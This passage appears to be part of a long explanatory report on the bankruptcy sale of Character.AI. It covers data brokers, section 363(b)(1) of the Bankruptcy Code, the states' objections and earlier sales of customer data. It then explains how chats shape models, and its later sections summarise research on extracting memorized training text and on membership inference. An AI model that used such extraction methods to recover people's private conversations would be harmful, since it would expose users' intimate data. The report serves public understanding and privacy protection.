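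Kim's study is limited as evidence about the chats. Kim did not buy the data, so the brokers' descriptions of it may have been inaccurate, and the study is nearly four years old. The brokers were offering lists and categories, not conversations. If information from Character.AI reached this market, it would probably be in that form, because a broker could add a field marked "insomnia" to its existing files without the work that four months of chats with a character would need first.

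The FTC's location-data cases show how brokers make such fields from raw records. In January 2024, the FTC settled with X-Mode Social and its successor Outlogic, which had sold precise location data from phones. The FTC alleged that X-Mode had created a custom segment for a clinical research company of people who had visited certain medical offices around Columbus, Ohio. X-Mode had inferred something about people's health from where they went, much as a language model could infer Renee's insomnia from what she wrote.

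CFA's mention of surveillance contractors has a parallel in the FTC's December 2024 case against Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel. The companies claimed to process more than 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion devices. The FTC alleged that Gravy sold lists based on sensitive traits, including health and religion, while Venntel supplied location data for government use. An agency that buys such data may be able to avoid seeking a warrant. The harm to Renee could therefore be much worse than an unwelcome advertisement, particularly if she had written about politics, drug use or her immigration status.

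Brokers can also get personal data from ad auctions, without buying it directly. Every bidder receives the bid request, including those that lose. In another case announced in December 2024, the FTC alleged that the broker Mobilewalla had kept data from auctions it did not win. Between January 2018 and June 2020, Mobilewalla collected more than 500 million advertising identifiers paired with precise locations, though not all of them came from auctions. If Character.AI's owner attached a segment such as "short of money" to its bid requests, companies that never showed Renee an ad could learn this about her. Leaving such labels out of the requests would prevent this.

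Buyers outside the brokerage business also want bankrupt companies' data. Smalley reports that Google offered the defunct Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data to train AI models. That purpose is quite different from advertising, but the offer shows that a buyer can want a company's data without planning to run its business.

Since 1 January 2026, California residents have been able to use the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform to ask all registered data brokers, more than 500 companies, to delete their information with a single request. Brokers had to start processing the requests on 1 August 2026 and must check for new ones at least every 45 days. A registered broker that bought data from Character.AI would have to delete the records it could match to a person who had made a request, unless an exemption applied.

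California's deletion system would not help Renee, because she lives in Minnesota. Even for Californians, it covers only companies that sell data about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Character.AI's owner has a direct relationship with its users, so a request through the state's system would not delete the chats on the company's servers. Even if Renee could file a request, a broker that held her conversations under a random number might be unable to link them to it, though a determined reader could work out who she was.

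### The company's reply

The company said on 2 December that the deal was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer", and this is fairly plausible as a description of what the buyer wants now. A buyer who wanted only the chats would also have to take on a business that loses millions of dollars a month, along with its models, contracts and some of its liabilities. Smirks and Pangs raised its bid well above the opening price to get all this. Nothing public identifies Octave Advisors as a data broker.

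But if the platform kept losing money, the new owner might change its plans and license the data or sell the business again. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that Smirks and Pangs "is committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of Character.AI. It does not list the standards, say how long the commitment lasts, or specifically rule out resale.

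The reply is much weaker on advertising, which the announcement does not mention. The company says the platform will keep running, and it earned almost half its revenue from ads in August. The new owner could keep every chat on its own servers and still use the chats to choose ads. It could also upload lists of users to a social network, as BetterHelp did, and truthfully say it had never sold user data to a data buyer.

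The promise to leave out under-18 accounts would not protect adults like Renee. The announcement also gives only Smirks and Pangs's reasons for wanting the platform, and the company does not say what the backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, would do with the chats.

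## What limits the transfer of chats to a buyer

Judge Shannon has to approve the sale before any buyer can use the chats in these ways. The Bankruptcy Code has a rule for customers' personal data, but it applies only if a company promised not to pass the data on. The parties disagree about whether Character Technologies made that promise.

### The rule in section 363(b)(1)

A company in Chapter 11 can usually sell its property if it persuades the judge that it has a sound business reason. In 2005, Congress added an exception for personal data, largely because of a dispute five years earlier over the customer list of Toysmart, a failed online toy shop. Under section 363(b)(1), the judge has to answer these questions in order:

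1. Did the company tell customers, in a policy still in force when it filed for bankruptcy, that it would not transfer their personally identifiable information to unaffiliated parties? If not, the exception does not apply.
2. If it did, is the proposed sale consistent with the policy anyway? If so, the sale can go ahead.
3. If it is not, has the US Trustee appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman, and has anyone shown that the sale would break another law? The judge may approve the sale only after the appointment and a hearing, and only if nobody has shown such a violation.

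The statute requires the judge to find only that "no showing was made" that the sale would break the law, so objectors such as the states have to prove that it would.

The ombudsman is an independent expert who advises the court but has no veto. The advice can cover the company's privacy policy, what customers could gain or lose, and less harmful alternatives. The US Trustee must appoint the ombudsman at least seven days before the hearing.

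Congress wrote the rule with customer lists in mind. Its definition of personally identifiable information covers names, home and email addresses, phone numbers, Social Security and credit card numbers, and other information about an identified person that would lead to someone contacting or identifying them. The definition clearly covers the email address of Renee, the invented Character.AI user in Duluth. It probably also covers her remarks about dispatching school buses, because they could identify her, but it may not cover a message saying only that she can't sleep. A court would probably treat an account and its chats together, since the company is selling them together. There seems to be no ruling, though, on how the definition applies to months of conversation with a chatbot.

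### What Character.AI's policy promised

Character.AI last updated its privacy policy on 1 July, so that version was presumably in force when the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. According to the Illinois Attorney General, the company told users in the policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". But the policy permits the transfer of personal information if the company is sold. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a summary of news coverage, reports that the company relies on this permission.

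Bot Mutiny, a website that follows the case, supports the company on this point. Its *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) argues that the bankruptcy safeguard applies only when a company has promised not to transfer user data, and that Character.AI's policy allows such transfers.

The two statements in the policy are compatible if "sell" has the narrow meaning that privacy laws often give it. California's consumer privacy law, for example, generally does not count it as a sale when a buyer takes over a business, including in bankruptcy, and receives customer data as part of it.

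An ordinary user would probably consider the transfer a sale. The winning bid is mostly cash, which is certainly monetary consideration, and the chats are among the assets included in the deal. The states also consider it a sale. If the judge finds the policy unclear, that helps the states, because courts often read unclear consumer terms against the company that wrote them.

The US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous", a more cautious position than the states'. Its request for earlier versions makes sense because section 363(b)(1) applies only to the policy in force on the filing date, so a company could in principle avoid the exception by deleting a promise a few months before bankruptcy. Nothing public shows that Character Technologies did this, but it made its July changes while looking for a buyer, so the versions are worth comparing.

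Earlier versions of the privacy policy could matter under other laws even if they don't count under section 363(b)(1). Since at least its 2004 case against Gateway Learning, the company behind Hooked on Phonics, the FTC has argued that a company needs customers' consent before applying a significantly weaker privacy policy to data it has already collected. If Renee had joined in 2023 under a stricter policy, Character.AI might still have to keep the promises it made to her then.

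The company seems to have the better argument on whether the July policy prohibited a transfer, because the policy specifically mentions a sale of the company. If the judge agrees, the special rule will not apply, but he must still decide whether to approve the sale and can refuse terms he considers unfair. Federal law also generally requires a bankrupt company to manage its property under state law, so the states could raise their other objections without the special rule.

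### The dispute before the auction

On 14 October, two days after the bankruptcy filing, 39 states and the District of Columbia sent the court nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its user data. The conditions covered child safety, age checks and privacy, and required a buyer to honour users' existing opt-outs. On 27 October, the US Trustee objected to the company's plans and asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman. The states joined that objection. Rijo (2026) reports that they thought it unclear whether the company meant to sell the whole platform (*39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman*).

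At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Shannon indicated that he would overrule the objections to the bidding rules. He did not require an ombudsman but encouraged the company to consider one, according to the legal news service MLex, whose report appears in *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*. The bidding rules governed how the auction would run, so his decision left open whether the chats could be part of a sale.

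The company published a template contract for the sale of the platform on 5 November. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of the attorneys general's nine conditions in it. The template excluded objections and investigations by attorneys general from its definition of a "material adverse effect", the contract's measure of serious problems on the seller's side, so a buyer would have had little basis for claiming that the states' opposition had changed the deal.

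By 18 November the court had ordered the appointment of an ombudsman, and the US Trustee had chosen Lucy L. Thomson (spelled "Thompson" in Oregon's announcement), a data privacy expert. She is to review any proposed sale of user accounts, chats, sensitive personal information or AI-related assets, according to *Keeping Kids Safe*, a press release from the Oregon Department of Justice (Nguyen, 2026). Her brief is wider than the one in the statute, which covers only personally identifiable information.

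The Oregon release calls her a "monitor" and a "watchdog", which makes her role sound stronger than it is. She can advise the judge, but the statute gives her no power to stop the sale or supervise the buyer afterwards. The judge may have appointed her without deciding that the policy prohibited a transfer, because he considered the question open or thought that an archive this sensitive justified independent advice.

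Thomson had 19 days between her appointment and the hearing on 7 December, well over the legal minimum. That is not long to review the conversations of more than 21 million US accounts, several versions of a privacy policy and a buyer whose backer was unknown when she started.

### The states' objection

The court docket dates the states' objection to the Smirks and Pangs deal to 20 November, but the Illinois Attorney General's press release gives the filing date as Monday the 23rd. By then the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general. Hong quotes their main argument, that "State law bars the Debtor from selling Character.AI users' personal information". They applied it particularly to chats that users wrote as minors and chats containing sensitive data.

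The states also objected to what the buyer could do after the sale. Duncan (2026) reports in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* that the buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data. According to the Illinois Attorney General, it could also hand the chats to an affiliate or a later owner without notifying anyone. The states added that the company had told bidders about its safety failures and possible legal liabilities but had not given the same information to the court, which had to protect the users.

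The states asked the judge to reject the proposed terms. At a minimum, they wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data and to include conditions protecting users. On 24 November the judge approved Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder, but that approval did not cover the transfer itself.

The claim that state law bars the sale matters most under section 363(b)(1), because it could supply the "showing" that the sale would break another law. The claim is harder to establish than the states suggest in their press releases. California's own privacy law exempts business transfers, as described above, and many other states have similar exemptions. The states' consumer protection arguments may be stronger, because they depend on what users were led to believe rather than on a technical definition of "sell".

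Some state and federal laws already provide part of the protection the states want. Since January 2025, a company that takes over a business covered by California's privacy law has had to honor opt-outs Californians gave the previous owner. The federal children's privacy law restricts disclosure of personal information from children under 13 without verified parental permission, but it does not cover a 15-year-old. Bot Mutiny reports that California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut also have chatbot safety laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the planned closing. The buyer would have to comply with those laws even if the sale order does not mention them.

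As of 6 December, neither a report by Thomson nor a written reply from the company to the states' objection appears to be public. Thomson could still advise the judge at the hearing, where the statute allows an ombudsman to speak. The company's announcement of 2 December comes closest to a public reply, but it does not address the states' legal arguments.

### What the signed contract does for users

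The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November contains several statements about privacy that were not in the template. According to Rijo, they cover users' consent, age checks, minors and the company's dealings with state attorneys general. They are representations, which are statements of fact by a seller to a buyer, and if they are false, the buyer may be able to withdraw or claim compensation. Character Technologies made them to Smirks and Pangs, not to users, and they expire when the sale closes.

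Suppose the company stated that it had all the consents it needed, and the buyer discovered in February that this was false. The buyer would probably have no remedy under these statements, and Renee never had one. The statements help her only indirectly, by giving the company a reason to check its records before closing.

The contract also requires a court sale order that approves the transfer of chats and account data "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Users are third parties to the contract, so requiring each user's consent before their chats are transferred would conflict with this term.

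The order must also find that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" with Character.AI before closing. A family suing over conversations from 2025 would have to seek payment from the bankrupt company, not the buyer. This should not protect the buyer if it misuses old chats itself. In the General Motors bankruptcy, a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the sale order did not shield the new company from claims based solely on its own conduct after the sale. The wording of the Character.AI order could still lead to disputes, because a claim over such misuse would involve both an old chat and a new use of it.

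The most important term for CFA's concern is that the order must not impose obligations that the buyer has not accepted. The judge is not bound by this term, since he can refuse to approve the sale. But if he insisted on a ban on resale, for example, Smirks and Pangs could presumably refuse to close, and Immersive Holdings would be next in line with a lower bid. The seller is losing millions of dollars a month, so letting a buyer go is risky, but the losses also give it a strong reason to persuade the buyer to accept reasonable conditions.

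The parties may have changed some of these terms. They reserved the right to amend the contract, and the auction raised the price. The company's statement that it will not transfer minors' accounts suggests that the data terms changed too, because its November list of assets had no such exclusion. No amended contract appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the terms on consent and liability remain.

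Whether the old privacy policy would bind a buyer is also disputed. Character.AI told users that their information would remain protected under the policy. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that the policy would bind the new owner, but that the owner could change its practices if consumers agreed. The states say the buyer would not have to follow the policy.

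The states are describing the terms of the sale, while Saubestre's view fits general consumer protection law, so these statements conflict less than they seem to. The FTC or a state could sue a new owner that broke the old promises, but it would first have to discover what the owner had done with data on private servers. A condition in the sale order would give the court a clear rule to enforce, and reporting requirements could make a breach easier to discover.

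### Finding the users who are under 18

The company has promised to exclude under-18 accounts and their associated data from the sale, which is the largest public concession so far. It says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that this exclusion is part of "the terms of the transaction", but it does not say how it will decide which accounts belong to minors.

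Relying on the age people gave at sign-up would miss any child who claimed to be an adult. Kentucky's attorney general has sued the company, alleging that the platform lacks meaningful age verification, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. When the company announced in 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for minors, Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing it, told Fortune (2025) that the company had not explained how its age checks would work.

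eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, later listed age assurance among the improvements that Character.AI had made or planned. Age assurance can mean checking an identity document, estimating age from a photo, or using software to infer it from a person's behaviour. The company may therefore know that some self-declared adults are minors, and it could exclude their accounts as well. The November list of assets shows that it keeps records of how it checked people's ages.

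These checks probably work best for people who still use the service. Someone who joined at 13, claimed to be 19 and stopped using it in 2023 may never have gone through an age check, because they left before the 2025 changes. The company could run age-estimation software over the old chats, but that would require examining millions of private conversations to decide which ones deserve protection. The software would also mistake some minors for adults and some adults for minors.

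Some invented numbers show how large those mistakes could be. About 18.9 million US accounts are not registered to minors. If 5% of them really belong to minors, that is 945,000. Software that caught 80% of these would still let about 189,000 through to the buyer. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the adults, nearly 900,000 adults would lose their chat histories. Making the software stricter would catch more children, but more adults would lose their histories.

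Character.AI could reduce the harm by holding back every account whose owner's age is in doubt and letting the owner prove their age later. Adults who still wanted their long-running stories could recover them, and abandoned accounts would stay out of the sale. This would fit the company's stated reason for transferring chats, which is to let existing users continue without interruption.

The announcement does not mention what happens to the minors' chats that are not sold. Character Technologies would still own them, but after the sale it would have no platform and few staff. Unless it deletes the chats, the states' objection to the sale could leave some of the most sensitive conversations with a company that has little reason or money to keep them secure, and creditors might later ask to sell them.

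### Earlier sales of customer data

Courts and regulators have faced this problem before. The best-known cases differed in what the companies had promised and where the data ended up.

| Company | What it told customers | Who objected | What happened to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toysmart, 2000 | It would never share their information with a third party | The FTC and dozens of states | The company destroyed the list |
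| RadioShack, 2015 | It would not sell or rent their information to anyone | Texas and dozens of other states, with concerns from the FTC | The buyer received a reduced set, with limits on its use |
| 23andMe, 2025 | It could transfer their information in a bankruptcy or sale | More than two dozen states | A nonprofit received the data and accepted privacy conditions |

Toysmart's customer records included names, addresses, shopping preferences and information about children. The FTC sued to stop the company from selling the records separately. They reached a settlement that allowed a sale only with the whole website, to a buyer in a related business that would follow Toysmart's privacy policy. The buyer would have needed customers' consent to use the records in a significantly different way. Many states thought even a sale on these terms would break Toysmart's promise to customers, and the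 judge declined to approve the settlement while there was no buyer. In early 2001, a subsidiary of Disney, Toysmart's majority owner, paid $50,000 to have the records destroyed.

RadioShack, an electronics chain, had data on about 117 million customers. Its case was also before Judge Shannon in Delaware. After mediation with the states, the buyer agreed to take only email addresses from the previous two years and seven of the 170 types of purchase data. Customers could opt out, and the buyer could not pass the data on. RadioShack had to destroy most of the remaining data, including payment card numbers.

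In the RadioShack case, Judge Shannon approved a sale that left out much of the company's customer data. The parties had negotiated those limits, so the case is weaker evidence of what he would impose on an unwilling buyer. Personal details are also harder to remove from chats than from purchase records. RadioShack could delete a column of phone numbers, but Renee's debts, marriage and sexual orientation may all appear in the same paragraph.

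The time limit would be easier to copy. Since Character.AI has far more accounts than active users, much of the archive must belong to people who no longer use it. A buyer could go without their chats and not interrupt anyone's story. Excluding accounts inactive for two years could protect many people with little effect on the continuing business, although it would leave less data for other uses.

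The DNA-testing company 23andMe had the policy closest to Character.AI's, because it reserved the right to transfer personal information in a bankruptcy. Arizona and other states still opposed the sale in *The States’ Objection to the Debtors’ Proposed Sale of Customers’ Assets* (2025). Several states had laws specifically requiring consent to disclose genetic data, which gave them a more precise argument than they may have for chats.

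The buyer, TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, paid $305 million. It agreed to follow the existing privacy policies, let customers delete their data and withdraw from research, notify them before the sale closed, and create a privacy advisory board. It also accepted limits on any later transfer of the genetic data. Most of the objecting states settled, and the judge approved the sale in June 2025 over the objections of the rest.

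These conditions are probably the most realistic model for Character.AI, since the companies' policies are similar. But TTAM's founder had run 23andMe for years and had publicly committed to its customers' privacy, whereas Smirks and Pangs has no such record and the public still knows little about its plans. The judge therefore has more reason to put the buyer's promises into the order.

### Conditions that would meet CFA's concern

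CFA did not ask for particular conditions, but its warning about advertisers, data brokers and surveillance contractors gives a way to compare them.

An order to follow the existing privacy policy might limit the buyer to the same uses as before, but for Character.AI this could leave a large gap. The company already sells advertising, and its policy appears to allow some tailored ads and sharing with advertising partners, so a new owner might argue that targeting Renee with a loan advertisement is an existing use. To stop this, the order would have to limit the use of chats to running the service and keeping users safe, and explicitly exclude advertising. It would also have to cover traits inferred from the chats, or the buyer could turn them into labels such as "short of money" and use those instead.

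A ban on resale would deal most directly with data brokers and surveillance contractors. It would have to cover licences, free transfers and traits inferred from the chats, as well as sales of the text. It should also cover the sale of Smirks and Pangs itself, because if its owner, Octave Fund I, sold the company to a data broker, the broker would control the chats even though their legal owner stayed the same. An order could prevent this by binding later owners and requiring notice to the court and the states. An agency could still obtain particular chats with a warrant or subpoena.

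Requiring users to opt in would protect people who never hear about the sale, because the buyer would not get their chats unless they agreed. Saubestre told Smalley that customers should have this choice "at the very least". The main objection is that few people answer such requests, so the buyer would receive far fewer chats. That problem is smaller for a chatbot than for an old customer list, since active users could choose the next time they opened the app. The signed contract is a bigger problem because it rules out further consent. The parties would have to change it, and someone would have to store the remaining chats until a deadline and then delete them.

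Deletion on request is easier to arrange because the platform can keep running while people decide. Many users would request it if they knew they could. After 23andMe went bankrupt, about 1.9 million customers had asked it to delete their data by June 2025. But someone who left Character.AI years ago may no longer use the email address on their account and may never learn that the chats are for sale. Deleting chats also cannot recover data the buyer has already shared, so users would need notice and time to respond before the sale closes. A separate problem is that deleting the chats may not remove what a model has learned from them.

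A ban on resale and a specific limit on advertising would together address most of CFA's warning about outside companies. Opt-in consent would also protect people who do not want the new owner to have their conversations, and deletion would help those who later change their minds. Excluding minors' accounts would give adults none of these protections.

The judge would also need to decide who can enforce the conditions. After the sale closes, Character Technologies will have little money or reason to check on the buyer, and users may never find out if the buyer breaks the conditions. The sale order could give the states the right to enforce its terms and require regular independent audits of where the chats, and any traits inferred from them, have gone.

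## How conversations become part of an AI model

Even if Judge Shannon kept every chat out of the sale, Smirks and Pangs would still receive AI models trained on users' interactions. How serious that is depends on how training changes a model and how much of any one conversation remains in it.

### How text changes the weights

A language model is a very long calculation. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model's weights turn the tokens so far into a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose the training text includes a sentence by Renee, the invented user in Duluth: "I haven't slept properly since we separated." Given everything up to "we", the model assigns "separated" a probability of 2%. The training software measures the error as −ln(0.02), or about 3.9, where a perfect prediction would score zero. It then works out how each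 weight affects the error and moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope of the error)

For a weight of 0.4, a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.0001, the new weight is 0.3998. After many such changes, the model might give "separated" a probability of 2.1% in the same place. The software usually averages the error over many texts before each step, so Renee's sentence accounts for only a small part of each adjustment.

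Pre-training repeats this step over a huge collection of text, mostly from websites, books and computer code, so that models learn what Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* calls "the patterns and connections between words". Fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic on a narrower set of data, such as conversations in which a character stays in role.

A common form of fine-tuning counts errors only on the chatbot's replies and uses the person's messages as context. This makes the model better at answering Renee but doesn't directly teach it to write what she wrote. The model could still learn her words if the sea captain repeated them in a reply. Nothing public shows whether Character Technologies trains on both sides of a conversation or only on the replies.

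Companies can also train on users' ratings, making the replies people prefer more probable relative to the alternatives. Some developers first train a separate model to predict the ratings, then use its scores to adjust the chatbot. In *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion* (2024), Aneesh Pappu and colleagues found that their models were much less likely to memorize data used this way than data used directly in fine-tuning. But text that a model had already memorized during fine-tuning mostly stayed memorized after the later training on preferences.

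None of these methods produces a searchable store of chats. The finished model has no entry for "mossgoblin" that an engineer could open or delete. Training on each sentence slightly changes a large share of the weights, so any one weight reflects a vast number of sentences.

The model is also too small to hold the archive. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. *Character.AI's Kaiju* (Ellis, 2025) reports that the smallest model in Kaiju, the company's in-house family, has 13 billion weights. If the estimate holds at that size, which is well above the sizes tested, the model could store about 5.9 gigabytes. In December 2022, the company said its service was generating more than a billion words a day, which is about 6 gigabytes of plain text, or perhaps 1 gigabyte when well compressed. The model could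 therefore hold roughly a week of compressed conversation if it stored nothing else.

This is an average, though, and a model can retain a few passages from its training almost word for word while keeping hardly any trace of most others.

### What Character.AI discloses about training

Character.AI trains its models on users' content by default. BAA Atlas' *Does Character.AI train on your data?*, which cites the company's model-training policy of June 2026, reports that people in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom can opt out in their settings. The opt-out applies only to new content and does not change existing models.

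Renee has no such setting in Minnesota. Terms.Law found no universal opt-out in the privacy policy that took effect on 1 July, which fits what Hengesbach and Winters found when they tested the service. Terms.Law also found a request in the policy that users not include sensitive personal information. That request is odd for a service with popular "therapist" characters, and few people are likely to read it before talking to one.

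Training on chats is normal in the industry. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the policies of six US developers, not including Character.AI, and reports that all six use chats for training by default. Most let users opt out. Character.AI is therefore unusual mainly in how intimate its chats are and in letting users opt out only in some countries.

DeleteMe, which sells privacy services, reports in its *Character AI Privacy Settings Guide* that Character.AI says it uses only some of the data and tries to remove personal information first. This probably removes most email addresses and phone numbers, which have recognisable formats. It is less likely to catch a remark that could identify someone indirectly, such as one about dispatching school buses in Duluth. Nothing public shows how well the filtering works.

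ConductAtlas reports that Character.AI may keep a publicly shared character active after its creator deletes their account. Some people base characters on themselves, so personal text may remain available for use after they delete their accounts.

### What Kentucky alleges

The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a state court on 8 January, alleges that Character.AI fine-tuned its model on data that users had already provided, "retroactively" putting it to a new use without their consent. It also alleges that the company concealed its use of children's data to improve the model.

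In its complaint, the state says that chatbots that imitated friendship led children under 13 to disclose names, ages, preferences and details of their emotions and health, without effective age checks or parental consent. The company then allegedly analysed those conversations to train its model and earn subscription revenue.

These are allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on them. Kentucky based part of its case on confidential company documents and redacted parts of the public version of its complaint. The paragraphs about training are not redacted, but they cite no documents, so a reader cannot tell whether they rest on internal records or on the company's public policies. They also do not identify a model, a date or a number of chats.

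Character.AI's disclosure supports the claim that it trains on users' interactions, but does not show whether children's chats were included or whether the company hid this. Jones also asks whether the company trained on the chats of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with the service's characters. The answer remains unknown.

Kentucky asks for the "disgorgement" of the company's gains, which here means handing over money. It does not ask the court to destroy the models.

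### Whose models they are

Character Technologies originally built its own models, which it said in December 2022 it had trained from scratch. Its investors saw the chats as a large part of the models' value. Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* quotes Sarah Wang, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In 2023, she praised companies that could create "a magical data feedback loop" by using customers' activity to improve their models.

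In August 2024, when its founders returned to Google, Character Technologies said it would make greater use of other companies' models "alongside our own" and put more effort into the training that follows pre-training, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2024). According to Kentucky's complaint, Google obtained a licence for the company's language model at about this time. It is unclear what Google received, but if it received copies of the weights, deleting Character Technologies' copies would not affect them.

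By mid-2025, the then chief executive, Karandeep Anand, was saying that the company relied more than ever on open models such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reports that it had stopped developing its own. The company fine-tuned open models and trained them on user feedback, according to Blockchain News' *Character AI Enhances Engagement with New Open Source Models*. One result was a model called PipSqueak. In August 2025, the company also released a tool for fine-tuning models like DeepSeek V3, according to the title of a company post recorded by NetAtlas (2025).

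The company's November 2025 post about Kaiju seems to contradict this, because it describes in-house models that handle millions of interactions a day. The most likely explanation is that the company documented its engineering work on Kaiju while it was moving to open models, as AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* says. Kaiju may therefore be an older model family that was still in use.

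In 2026 the company replaced several older models with a set called Pipsqueak 2, according to 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like*. There seems to be no public information on which model Pipsqueak 2 is built on, or on whether the company kept the weights of the models it retired. The November asset list covers all of the company's models, so the buyer could receive old in-house models as well as newer ones built on open weights.

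This difference affects whether chats can be removed from a model. Renee's private conversations were presumably not in DeepSeek or Llama when their developers released them, so Character.AI could go back to those weights and train again without her chats. Whether it could do the same with Kaiju depends on whether the pre-training data included chats, which the company has not disclosed.

### Three meanings of "built into the models"

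CFA's claim, as Rijo reports it, could mean that a model can reproduce a chat, that someone can detect that a chat was in the training data, or that the chats influenced how the model behaves.

The claim about influence is almost certainly true of any model that the company trained on chats, because training is meant to change the model's weights. But one person's chats have a tiny effect, and the model would behave almost exactly the same without Renee's. Millions of conversations together may make the characters convincing, but that mostly affects who profits from users' words and doesn't expose Renee's debts to anyone.

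It is hard to detect whether a model was trained on a particular text. Researchers call this membership inference, and it usually relies on a model assigning slightly higher probabilities to text from its training data. Michael Duan and colleagues found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that in most settings these methods barely beat guessing. In *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), Jamie Hayes and colleagues used much more computation, training many comparison models with and without particular texts. This worked better, but in practical settings its score stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Renee could not rely on such a test to find out whether the company had used her chats. The company's training records would be much better evidence.

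The most worrying possibility is that a model memorizes conversations it was trained on, retaining the text closely enough to reproduce it. European data protection authorities have warned that personal information can sometimes be recovered from models in this way. A common test for memorization is to give a model the start of a training passage and check whether it continues with the same words.

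A single attempt can miss a memorized passage, because chatbots choose partly at random among likely tokens. In *Measuring Memorization in Language Models via Probabilistic Extraction* (2025), another team led by Hayes therefore measured the chance of seeing a passage at least once in many attempts. If the model produces the passage with probability p on each try, the chance that it fails to appear in one try is 1 − p. The chance that it fails to appear in n independent tries is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one appearance is:

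1 − (1 − p)^n

A passage with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing on each try has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 tries (1 − 0.999^1,000).

For most text, p is far smaller than that, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a 90% chance, the passage has a probability of about 0.5%, and a thousand tries would almost certainly produce it. If each token has a 50% chance, which is still a very good guess, the probability falls to about one in a quadrillion, and a billion tries would have about a one-in-a-million chance of producing the passage.

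The formula also assumes that someone can recognise the passage when it appears. This is difficult with Character.AI because its models routinely write convincing fiction about troubled people. A stranger who saw a confession about two credit cards and a separation could not tell whether it came from a real person, though someone who knew Renee might recognise her.

CFA's letter can be read as claiming either that conversations influence Character.AI's models or that they can be recovered from them. The first claim is well supported, but the second is unproven because there seems to be no published test of memorization in Character.AI's models.

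### What makes memorization more likely

Models are much more likely to reproduce text that is repeated in their training data. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues, in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (2022), found that models generated a passage appearing ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one appearing once. Famous books show the same pattern in newer models. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025). For about 42% of the first Harry Potter book, the model could reproduce 50-token excerpts at least half the time. The figure for *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, was 0.13%.

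Models also reproduce more of their training text when they are larger or when the prompt is longer. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages reproduced by about 19 percentage points. With their 6-billion-weight model, lengthening the prompt from 50 to 450 tokens raised the share from 33% to 65%. The researchers deliberately included many repeated passages in their sample, so these rates are far higher than would be expected for ordinary text. The finding about prompts means that a person who already has a good part of a chat is the most able to recover it.

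*Hubble* (2025), by Johnny Wei and colleagues, comes closest to testing what happens to private details. The researchers trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights. They trained one model in each pair on ordinary text and the other on the same text with added passages, such as invented biographies. Memorization depended on how often a passage appeared relative to the size of the training set. A password that appeared once in a small training set was easier to recover than the same password in a large one. Models could also forget sensitive text that appeared only early in training.

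Fine-tuning is the stage of most concern because its datasets are much smaller than those used in pre-training, and companies often train on them more than once. Fine-tuning also comes last, so there is little later training to erase details of the conversations.

A chat that appears only once in a large training set is unlikely to be reproduced word for word. Jing Huang, Diyi Yang and Christopher Potts found in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) that a model generally needs a fair amount of repetition to memorize a passage. To illustrate roughly, suppose a passage seen ten times has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being reproduced on each try. If Kandpal's ratio held, a passage seen once would have a one-in-a-million chance per try, or about a 0.1% chance over a thousand tries. That is reassuring for Renee, but across millions of accounts, a few people's chats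 could still be reproduced.

A message that Renee typed once may also appear in the training data many times. Suppose she mentions her debts near the start of a 400-message chat, and the company makes a separate training example from each of the captain's replies and the conversation before it. Her message could then appear in nearly 200 examples. The repetition would matter most if the company also trained the model to predict users' messages. Software that looks for duplicate chats might not detect it, because there is only one chat. Some users also create repetition by pasting the same description of themselves into every new conversation.

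Millions of chats with a popular character begin with the same greeting. Models trained on those chats are probably far more likely to memorize that greeting than anything a single user wrote.

A buyer who received both the chats and the models could read the chats in a database and would have no reason to extract them from the models. Memorization matters if the court or the company keeps some chats out of the sale but includes models trained on them, which could happen with minors' chats under the company's present promise. The buyer would then have the models' weights and could measure the probability a model assigns to any passage, without the limits of a public app.

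### Ways to remove the chats

The methods differ greatly in cost, and the cheap ones prove little about the weights.

| Method | Effect on the weights | Likely cost | Proof of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
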